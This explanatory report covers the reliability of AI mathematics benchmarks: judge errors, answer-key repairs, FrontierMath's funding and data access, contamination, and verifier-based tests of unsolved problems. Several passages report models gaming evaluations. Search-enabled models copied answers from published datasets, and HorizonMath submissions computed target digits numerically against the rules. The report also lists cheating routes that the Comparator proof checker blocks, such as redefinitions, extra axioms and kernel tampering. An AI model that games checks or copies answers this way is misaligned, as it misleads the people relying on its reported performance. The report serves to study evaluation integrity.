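Answers can be marked wrongly even when the key is correct. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. They first cleaned up 15% of the problem statements and set aside other problems that couldn't be marked by comparing final answers, such as those that asked for a proof. Then they had two AI judges mark the same answers from five models.

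Gemini 3 Pro came first when GPT-5 mini judged the answers, but not when the test's original judge, Omni-Judge, did. The two judges' scores differed most on the hardest problems, by 12 points for one model. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the examined cases where the test itself was not at fault, usually because it treated equal expressions as different.

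The test was at fault in 14 of the 100 cases. One problem was to find all pairs of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and the same pairs reversed, but (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every such pair. GPT-5 mini, which was told to treat the key as correct, marked this answer wrong.

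HLE could have the same problem. Its official judge is a version of o3-mini from January 2025, which now grades the answers of much stronger models. Many HLE answers are short enough that a weaker judge won't matter, but 41% of the exam is mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look very different. If the judge sometimes rejects correct answers, the highest score a model can realistically reach is lower than it would be from errors in the answer key alone.

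### Do repairs favour the models?

The HLE-Verified and FrontierMath audits both used AI models to look for errors. If several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, a reviewer may be tempted to adopt it, and the models' scores would then rise even if their answer was wrong.

One repair in HLE-Verified shows how hard this can be to judge. The question concerns speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A "draft" model proposes the next token, and a "target" model accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely each of them considers that token:

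acceptance probability = min(1, P_target / P_draft)

The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model fills both roles. The original answer was "less than 1", because the two roles use different numerical routines on a graphics chip, which produce slightly different probabilities. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, arguing that the question was about the algorithm and not the hardware. They are right in theory, but the question's author seems to have had a real system in mind, and HLE's makers had asked for this kind of hands-on knowledge. Under the new key, the correct answer is the textbook one, which a model is more likely to give.

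Zhai and colleagues treated agreement between models as a reason to look again, never as proof. Human experts made the final decisions, but they started from material the models had produced. The published prompts instruct one model to propose a correct answer after reading earlier models' responses, and another to choose between the candidates.

There is no sign that the auditors favoured their employer, Alibaba. The seven models finished in the same order on the repaired exam as on the original, apart from a tie that the repairs broke. Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, gained 8.2 points, slightly less than the average of 9. But stable rankings don't rule out a shift towards answers that most models share, because that would raise all their scores together.

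The last two columns of the results table, which are harder to interpret, show the models scoring between 43% and 52% on the repaired questions and between 24% and 48% on the others. Grok 4.1, the weakest of the seven, does almost twice as well on the repaired questions as on the others. This would happen if the repairs had moved the answer key towards answers that the models have in common.

A more innocent explanation is that HLE's screening tended to let through questions with wrong keys, even when the questions were easy, and correcting the keys would let weaker models score on them. The "other" column also includes the uncertain questions, some of which probably have wrong answers. Giving the repaired questions to experts who haven't seen any model's answers could show how much each explanation contributes.

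Audits are also biased in which errors they find, because reviewers are more likely to recheck a question that strong models keep failing than one where the models' answers match the key. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, the error tends to go uncorrected and the model keeps its credit. Such an audit can therefore make scores slightly too high even if every correction is right.

None of this makes it likely that most of the reported errors are false. HLE's makers found a 15% disagreement rate with human solvers, and anyone who knows the subject can confirm many of the mathematical errors. That risk is greatest where the evidence is thin or the question is open to interpretation. It is smaller for FrontierMath, because mathematicians can settle a disputed answer with a proof. But most FrontierMath problems are private, so outsiders can't check the corrections, whereas Alibaba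 has published its revised questions and a record of what changed.

### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

HLE's makers announced their own repaired version, HLE-Rolling, in the *Nature* paper of January 2026. They could draw on thousands of questions submitted after the original release, which they had reviewed by hand to build a second held-out set.

The version of September 17, 2026, which followed a year of checks, corrected the key, which raises scores, and replaced easy questions with harder ones, which lowers them. If each change moved a model's score by eight points, the total would stay the same and would not show that the key had improved. Scale Labs announces this version on its leaderboard page, but the scores listed there are for the public questions of the original exam.

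The makers also issued HLE-Diamond in 2026. It has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Models get one attempt at each question, without tools, and another model checks the answers. HLE-Diamond is one of the nine tests in version 5 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and counts for 10% of the total. Artificial Analysis has moved the original HLE to its list of legacy tests.

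*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) gives an early HLE-Diamond score of 68%, for Claude Opus 5.5. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three points. The best score without tools on the original exam was 54.8% in late November, but the 13-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the repairs, because the two scores may come from different models and HLE-Diamond has a different mix of questions. Scoring one model's answers to the original exam on only the questions that HLE-Diamond kept would show how much of the difference comes from the selection.

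## Who paid for the tests and who could see them

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns most of its problems. In December 2024, it announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test, when the previous best was 2%. The public learned of the funding on the day of the announcement, but learned only a month later that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions.

### The commission

The technology investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached a deal with OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which became Tiers 1–3, and later paid for the harder Tier 4. Under the agreement, Epoch AI can test any company's models on the 300 problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions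 or answers to anyone else.

Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before presenting o3 on December 20. That day Epoch AI added a footnote to the FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI had not yet explained who owned the problems or had the solutions.

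In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role, even after the o3 announcement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them. This matters because a mathematician might be glad to help an independent group measure AI but unwilling to help OpenAI build it.

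Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. He said that the contract had stopped the organisation from revealing the funding earlier, and that Epoch AI should have "pushed harder for the ability to be transparent". Some contributors had known that an AI company was paying, but not which one. Many had not known that any AI company was involved, though Epoch AI later clarified that the contract had never prevented it from telling them this.

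Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 in any way. But OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about this when the magazine published Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, used the words "manipulative and disgraceful" to describe how OpenAI had presented o3. He wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained on the problems "directly or indirectly".

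### Could access have raised the score?

Late disclosure was a fault whether or not it affected any result, and Epoch AI admitted it. OpenAI's access clearly could have raised o3's score.

The most obvious way to benefit from access to the problems would be to train a model on them and their solutions, so that it could recall the answers. The verbal agreement ruled this out, but nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company kept to it. A company could also test many versions of a model on the problems and keep the one that scored best, without training on the problems at all.

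Suppose a company has ten equally good versions of a model, each with a 20% chance of solving a typical problem, and tests them on 180 problems. The standard error of each score is three points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the ten will be 4.6 points above 20% on average, by luck. For versions with a 2% chance, the same procedure adds less than two points, so this kind of luck can't raise a 2% model's score to 25%. Developers can also use repeated testing to learn which training methods work on hard mathematics. The resulting improvement would be real but partly tailored to this test, and OpenAI's competitors had no such opportunity.

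A held-out set is the usual safeguard, but Epoch AI's staff gave different accounts of theirs. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had access to a large part of FrontierMath but not to an "unseen-by-OpenAI hold-out set". Elliot Glazer wrote that Epoch AI was still developing the set. He believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model itself. The official statement then said that Epoch AI was finalising a set of 50 problems, so the set was unfinished when OpenAI announced its score. The statement also said that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, which means OpenAI would see part of the set that Besiroglu had called unseen.

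The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the 50 problems were not a held-out set, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve them just as Epoch AI could. Glazer had written that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its results. Romer replied that this reasoning works in science, where a lie can end a career, but not in a market where one firm may win everything. In such a market, he argued, a lie only has to go undetected until the firm is too far ahead to catch.

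Romer was right about the problem set's weakness, although he had no evidence that OpenAI had paid anyone to solve the problems. His prediction that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3 was at least partly wrong.

### Two scores for o3

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and Epoch AI published its own results two days later, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported. Epoch AI, which OpenAI funded, gave the model a score of about 10%, less than half of what OpenAI had announced. Epoch AI's best score for o3, 18.7%, was also well below OpenAI's figure.

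The two results do not necessarily conflict. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's, according to BusinessGhana. Candid.Technology quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying the score of over 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". This means OpenAI let the model do far more computing on each problem than an ordinary user could.

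The model had changed as well. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the released version for cost and speed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version, called the public o3 a different model and said that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. Computing power can also affect scores. In the foundation's earlier tests on ARC-AGI-1, the December model scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% without the limit.

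OpenAI's harness and its choice of problems may also have played a part, as Epoch AI suggested. Epoch AI used a later and harder set, in which the share of problems from Tiers 1 and 2 had fallen from 75% to 60%. Suppose o3 solved problems only in those two tiers, and at the same rates in both sets. Its score would then fall from 25% to

25% × 60/75 = 20%

If o3 also solved some Tier 3 problems, the fall would be smaller. So the harder mix explains at most about five of the 15 points, unless the newer problems were also harder than others in their tier. The model version, the computing power and the harness probably explain most of the rest. The published scores don't show how much each contributed, because all three changed at once. OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3-mini differed by even more, at 32% and 11%.

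The gap is not evidence that OpenAI's models had learned the answers. A model that had memorised solutions should do well whoever runs the test, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems in Epoch AI's set too. But Epoch AI's test doesn't rule out that access raised the December model's original 25%, because Epoch AI tested a different model. To find out, someone would have to run the December version on problems that OpenAI had never seen, and OpenAI did not release that version.

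### Held-out problems and later models

For some later OpenAI models, Epoch AI compared problems that OpenAI could access with held-out ones. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had all 290 private questions in version 1 of Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. For Tier 4, OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems. It had neither for the other 20, so they are a much better held-out set than the one Romer criticised.

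| Model | Part of the test | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI held them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

All three models did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had never had than on those it had. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". That is correct, but it doesn't prove that access gave no advantage. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, chance would produce a difference as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's only about 3% of the time, so the held-out problems are probably easier for models. That could hide a benefit from access. The three results are also not independent,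 because they come from the same 48 problems.

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the rest. The margin of error on that difference is about 15 points either way, so it could easily be chance, but a true advantage of 20 points is also possible. Because OpenAI had all the questions in those tiers, the comparison can't measure any benefit from having the questions without the solutions.

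Testing a competitor's model on the same two groups would help. If A is a model's score on the accessible problems and H its score on the held-out ones, then

advantage from access = (A − H) for OpenAI's model − (A − H) for the competitor's model

GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the accessible Tier 4 problems and 55% on the held-out ones, a gap of −30 points. If a competitor's model scored 20% and 50%, its gap would also be −30, which would suggest that the held-out problems were easier. If it scored 10% and 60%, its gap would be −50, and OpenAI's model would have done 20 points better on the accessible problems than expected from the competitor's gap. With only 48 problems, this estimate would be very rough, but it would account for differences in difficulty.

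The errors that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026 provide another, indirect check for memorisation. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board after the corrections and that the ranking of models stayed similar. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly went from 35% to 73% on Tier 4. That rise is hard to explain if the model had memorised much of the old answer key, because it would have learned the key's mistakes too and lost marks when they were corrected.

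When Epoch AI released the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Anthropic did not have OpenAI's access, so a company can reach very high scores without it. All this makes it unlikely that memorised answers explain much of the progress on FrontierMath. It doesn't rule out a smaller benefit from using the problems to guide development, and it is weak evidence about the o3 result of December 2024.

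### The terms since then

Epoch AI has become more open about industry involvement in FrontierMath. The test's main page now has a notice that OpenAI supports the project, and Epoch AI has promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. But OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the test, as Epoch AI states on its page for version 2.

Besides funding questions, companies sometimes support the testing of their own models. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 and provided computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish its findings. Grok 4 scored only 2% on Tier 4. OpenAI gave Epoch AI early access to GPT-5.4 and credits for repeated runs of GPT-5. Such help makes testing cheaper and faster, but a tester that depends on it may hesitate to offend the company providing it.

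Running a test can also expose the questions, because if a model runs on its developer's servers, every question passes through them. Epoch AI avoided this with DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights are public, by running it on the hosting service Fireworks instead of DeepSeek's servers. If only the developer can run a model, testers have to rely on the developer's promise not to keep or use the questions.

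*AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a blind test of a system that uses AI agents to help mathematicians. Epoch AI's staff typed the Tier 4 problems into the system and collected the answers. The developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them during the test, so they couldn't adjust the system in response. It solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, a record at the time. The test had no limit on tokens or on calls to the underlying models, so the result isn't directly comparable with scores from Epoch AI's usual harness.

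### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) named both organisations behind it from the start, but they had their own ties to AI companies. Scale AI, which sponsored the prizes, earns much of its money by supplying training data to AI developers, so it was ranking the models of its customers or potential customers. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who is listed as a member of the exam's team. Dan Hendrycks, who led the project at the Center for AI Safety, was a safety adviser to xAI and became an adviser to Scale AI in November 2024, taking a symbolic salary of one dollar for each role.

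These ties could have influenced the exam, but there is no sign that they distorted the published scores. The questions are public, so anyone with access to a model can repeat the test and could easily expose a false score. The makers had more opportunity to favour a company when they chose which models to screen questions with, because a model not used for screening has an advantage on the finished exam. xAI's Grok 2 was not used and still scored only 3.0%, so xAI gained little, if anything.

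A model may learn the answers to HLE's published questions, even if nobody intends it, because developers collect training text from the internet. The exam's private set, which Scale AI describes as equal to the public one in quality and difficulty, could reveal this, but the company publishes no scores on it.

A comparison using those scores could be much more informative than FrontierMath's. If the private set had 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference between a model's public and private scores would be about five points for scores near 50%, compared with 15 on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3. Scale AI could publish these differences for the leading models without revealing any questions. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how much of the rise in HLE scores comes from exposure to the answers.

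Private questions also get used up. Those that the makers moved into HLE-Rolling can no longer serve as a check on new models.

### When models look up the answers

Contamination can also happen during the test, if a model can search the web. HLE's makers removed easily searchable questions using the search tools of early 2025 (search-enabled GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Perplexity's Sonar models). Later models may find answers that these missed. Since the release, a model can also find the exam itself, with its answers, on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets.

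In 2025, researchers at Scale AI studied whether models that could search the web found test answers online. On HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA (a test of short factual questions), the models found the dataset with its answers for about 3% of questions. Some wrote in their reasoning that they had done so. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

If only 3% of questions are affected, copying can add at most three points to a score, and the fall the researchers measured is worth about half a point. This is too little to explain the rise in HLE scores when models use tools. But newer models search for longer and try more sources, and people have posted the questions on other sites too. A low rate in 2025 is therefore only weak evidence that copying added little to a score from late 2026, unless the tester blocked the relevant sites and checked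 the transcripts.

Models can find research papers online that help them solve FrontierMath's private problems, even though the problems themselves are not online. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. This isn't contamination in the usual sense, because Epoch AI allows models to look up papers and the preprint was not part of the test. Good mathematicians also use earlier papers this way. But the model's use of the preprint makes its solution weaker evidence that it could have found the key idea by itself.

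Search may also explain an unusual result from October 2025, when Epoch AI combined 127 runs of various models on Tiers 1–3. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. Epoch AI thinks search is the likely reason, since some problems require adapting obscure results. But OpenAI had conducted ChatGPT Agent's 16 runs itself, and Epoch AI only graded the answers. OpenAI had the solutions to 82% of the problems, so 11 or 12 of the 14 would probably be among them even if access gave no advantage. Even if all 14 were, that could still be chance, so this result can't show whether access helped.

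### Secrecy, independence and cost

Epoch AI has tried a different arrangement for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of questions that mathematicians have failed to solve. Schmidt Sciences supported the work with a grant. The questions are public, but Epoch AI charges a fee for the programs that check proposed solutions. It has committed to offering everyone access on the same terms and giving no one exclusive access. A buyer whose AI solves a problem must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem.

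| Test | Source of money | Who can see the questions | Who can check the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | OpenAI | Epoch AI and OpenAI, plus ten public samples | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for most problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | OpenAI | Epoch AI, OpenAI for part of the set, plus two public samples | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for the same part |
| HLE, public set | Scale AI for the prizes | anyone | anyone |
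| HLE, private set | Scale AI for the prizes | the makers | the makers |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Schmidt Sciences and fees | anyone | Epoch AI, and anyone who pays for the programs |

Secret questions are harder to train on, but outsiders can't check whether they are sound. FutureHouse and Alibaba audited HLE without asking permission, and FutureHouse reported its first findings within six months of the exam's release. FrontierMath was 18 months old when Epoch AI announced that about a third of its problems appeared to have fatal errors. During that time, other researchers could examine only the public samples, one of which also had a mistake.

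Keeping the questions secret also costs more, because the organisation that holds them has to run or supervise the tests. If an AI company pays for this, people will reasonably wonder what it gets in return. Charging all companies on equal terms removes any one company's special advantage, but the tester still depends on the industry for money.

Open Problems has no answer key for a model to memorise, because nobody knows the answers yet. But once someone solves a problem, Epoch AI publishes the solution and removes the problem from the set. Replacing it means finding another unsolved problem that mathematicians care about and whose solution a computer can check.

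## Tests made of unpublished and unsolved problems

Someone already knows the answer to every question on an ordinary exam, so a model may have seen it in training. If the answer key is wrong, a better model can lose marks for answering correctly. Test makers can avoid both problems by asking questions that nobody has answered yet. They can also use questions that a mathematician has answered without publishing the solution, which at least guarantees that an answer exists.

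Unsolved problems also help put AI companies' announcements in context. Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat his other objections that outsiders often can't tell what the attempts cost, how much human mathematicians helped or how much of a solution was already in the literature. After OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success, as thezvi reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. On a fixed list of problems, the failures count too. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes such a list as "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions.

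Answers to unsolved problems are hard to mark because there is no answer key. The test maker needs either problems whose solutions a computer can check or experts willing to read the proofs.

### Objects that are hard to find and easy to check

A Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a square grid with 668 rows and 668 columns. Every entry is +1 or −1, and any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill in the grid, so no computer could try them all. But a computer can check a proposed grid in moments by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows.

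Finding this matrix was one of the tasks in FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI launched in January 2026 with 14 problems and expanded to 50 in July. Each problem has its own program for checking answers, called a verifier. Some problems require a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can check every case. For these, the model submits an algorithm, and the verifier tries it on numbers too large for a brute-force search. Passing this test is strong evidence that the algorithm works in general, but doesn't prove it.

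The people who contributed the pilot problems also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of solving each one. The guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, though Epoch AI reports that many contributors thought their guesses might be no better than noise.

A verifier can confirm that an object has the right properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. If none exists, the task can't be solved. Epoch AI estimates, from very rough guesses about each problem, that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of its 50 tasks are unsolvable as posed. Other objects may exist but be too large for the verifier to handle, and Epoch AI removed a problem for this reason in September 2026. It had removed two others in July because their verifiers might have rejected correct solutions.

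Even when the verifier accepts a solution, it can be hard to say whether people or AI found it. On August 11, 2026, Epoch AI marked a problem about the Mathieu group M23 as solved by humans. The team that solved it had used AI, and one member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. The next day, Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, although the credit went to three people and Anthropic's model Claude. In September, Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI".

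HorizonMath uses the same approach, but anyone can download its verifiers. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, describe a current version with 113 problems, up from 101. Ten of them already have solutions and serve as a comparison. Many of the others ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can calculate only as a decimal. One such number, about 1.77425, comes from an integral in a calculation about spinors, which are objects used in physics. GPT-5.4 Pro found the formula

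Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits. HorizonMath normally requires 20, and Wang and colleagues treat a match as a strong conjecture until someone proves it.

A model could also match all the digits by submitting a program that computes the integral numerically, which would explain nothing. The rules forbid this, and another AI model checks each submission for such tricks. GPT-5.4 Pro solved eight problems (7%) within the rules. Another 43 of its answers had the right digits but broke the rules, so without this check it would have scored about 45%. If the check missed one in 20 rule-breaking answers, it would let through about two false solutions, compared with three real ones on unsolved problems. Experts therefore still have to examine every apparent discovery, as they did for the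 six in the paper.

GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, got the best score on HorizonMath, 11.5%. More than half of that came from the comparison problems. It found solutions to six of the 103 unsolved problems, just under 6%. Some of the rest may be impossible. One task is to construct three 10-by-10 Latin squares that fit together in a certain way, and mathematicians don't know whether such a set exists.

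### Proofs that a computer can check

Most open problems can't take this form because they ask for a proof of a general statement. But if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, a small program called the kernel can check every step. A proof that passes is correct unless Lean has a bug.

Epoch AI used Lean for FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). A model must either prove or disprove a conjecture, so false conjectures can be solved too. The only unsolvable ones would be those that can't be proved or disproved from Lean's axioms.

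Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose the conjectures from the 652 unsolved problems on a website he runs. He had criticised people for treating the whole website as a test of AI, because many of its problems were obscure and AI had solved them with small changes to well-known methods. For this set he wanted problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that standard.

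The choice of problems reflects Bloom's tastes. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairs all have different sums. A single new idea might settle all seven. A problem about colouring the plane appears as three conjectures, one for each possible answer. A model that proved one could also disprove the other two, and would score three points.

#### Guarding against cheating

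Google DeepMind's library of formal conjectures already had Lean versions of 50 of the 68 statements. Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Submissions go to Comparator, a proof checker that Lean's developers built to withstand deliberate cheating.

Comparator rejects any submission whose definitions differ from a trusted copy, so a model cannot make a conjecture about prime numbers trivial by redefining "prime". It also allows only Lean's three standard axioms, which prevents a model from assuming the conjecture as an extra one. Switching off the kernel's checks or tampering with the software on the model's own machine would not help either, because only the text of the proof leaves that machine and Comparator runs it through the kernel again elsewhere.

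The models have no internet access, but they can use Python, a computer algebra system and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dating up to 2022.

Comparator can't check whether the Lean statement means what Erdős meant. OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 came with Lean proofs, but a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That October, OpenAI released a much larger set of results, 42% of which had complete Lean proofs. Four days later, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from the release and repaired 14.

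Writing a proof in Lean can also take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance problem in May 2026, the ordinary proof was 18 pages. The later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that wasn't yet in Lean's library. A model could find the right idea for one of the 68 conjectures but run out of money before it finished writing the proof in Lean. A model also gets no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply some other famous unsolved problem, although mathematicians would often value that highly.

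### Two problems out of 68

Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, 5.1, solved none. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, whose problems have known answers.

Epoch AI then ran the same model many more times, often with larger budgets. Over all its attempts, which cost more than $220,000, GPT-6 Astra solved five conjectures at least once:

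| Problem | What GPT-6 Astra showed | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Erdős was wrong about how tightly certain sets of numbers can be packed | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Networks sufficiently close to being two-colourable never need more than three colours | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from a set of numbers must involve many different primes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
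| 548 | A network with enough connections contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fractional growth rate from 1 up to 2 occurs in a certain problem about networks | 1 of 3 | $617 |

By itself, a score of two against zero is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than the other models. If two problems were each solved by only one of two equally good models, the same model would solve both about half the time. The repeated attempts at problem 74 are stronger evidence. After its first success, GPT-6 Astra solved the problem five more times in five attempts, always for less than $300. The other four models each tried it once and failed. If all nine attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the chance that all five successes would be GPT-6 Astra's is 1 in 126.

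#### The oldest problem on the list

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, and the goal is to find how small the largest number in a set of a given size can be. For example, the sets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 both have this property, but the largest number is 8 in the first and 7 in the second.

Call the largest number N, and suppose there are n numbers in the set. There are 2ⁿ possible selections, including the empty one, and their totals all lie between 0 and nN. For these totals to be different,

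nN + 1 ≥ 2ⁿ

so N must be at least roughly 2ⁿ/n. Erdős believed that the true limit was much higher, and that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For the powers of two that fraction is a half. For 3, 5, 6, 7 it is 7/16, or about 0.44, and the best general construction that people had found brought it down to 0.22.

GPT-6 Astra proved that there is no such limit. For any fraction, however small, some set of this kind has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The proof builds the sets from a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero. It doesn't give the size of set needed for a particular fraction, though Bloom thinks this could probably be found with a little more work.

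### What a bigger budget buys

GPT-6 Astra solved problem 1 during the scored run, but Epoch AI later excluded the solution because it had cost $405 at the model's actual prices, over the limit of $300. Attempts could exceed the limit because OpenAI had not yet published those prices during the run. Epoch AI tracked spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high, so failed attempts ran on until they had actually cost $545 to $572. With a limit of $405, the same run would have scored 4.4% instead of 2.9%.

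The repeated attempts give a rough idea of the score at other budgets. For each of the five problems, the calculation below takes the share of attempts that had succeeded by a given cost, then adds the shares together:

| Budget per problem | Problems solved, on average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.3 | 0.5% |
| $200 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| $300 | 2.0 | 2.9% |
| $700 | 2.9 | 4.3% |
| $1,400 | 3.2 | 4.7% |

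The last two figures may be too low, because some failed attempts stopped before spending that much. The attempts also used different software setups, and a model may work differently if told its budget is smaller. Still, the same model could have scored below 1% or above 4%, depending on where Epoch AI set the spending limit.

More money didn't help with most of the list. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, between two and five on each, and none succeeded. It puts the average cost of a solution at about $10,000 in the scored run and more than $44,000 across all the attempts.

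The solutions may also reflect which proofs could be written in Lean within the model's budget. Bloom describes the arguments for problems 74 and 126 as elementary, and the proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, as surprisingly short. The conjecture had been open since 1962. The proof counts certain orderings of a network's points in two ways, and the two counts show that a network without the required tree can't have too many connections. The model might have been able to write a proof that needed more advanced theory, but not within its budget.

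### Unpublished proofs and expert referees

First Proof tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not published. Its organisers, who include Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford and Lauren Williams of Harvard, collect the problems. The AI systems write full proofs, and experts read and referee them, as mathematicians normally do with each other's proofs.

The first batch, in February 2026, was a pilot that let companies run their own tests. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten problems and says their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that the companies' internal systems did far better than the models they sold to the public.

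For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran four systems themselves and accepted only publicly available models. Thirty referees graded 39 proofs without knowing who or what had written them. The best system solved six or seven of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. The best system was built around the same model but could also use models from other companies when it made no progress. The scores are ranges because the referees accepted proofs with small, easily repaired faults and couldn't always agree on which faults were small.

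The third batch followed in October, with five systems, 24 hours for each and no human help. Every problem had a known solution of at most 12 pages. This time a wrong answer could cost marks, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof. First Proof (2026) reported these results:

| System | Solved | Cost in October | Cost in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, built on GPT-6 Astra in October | 9 of 10 | $1,888 | $3,200 |
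| OpenAI's model alone (GPT-6 Astra in October) | 7 of 10 | $36 | $117 |
| System built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 of 10 | about $2,000 | not entered |

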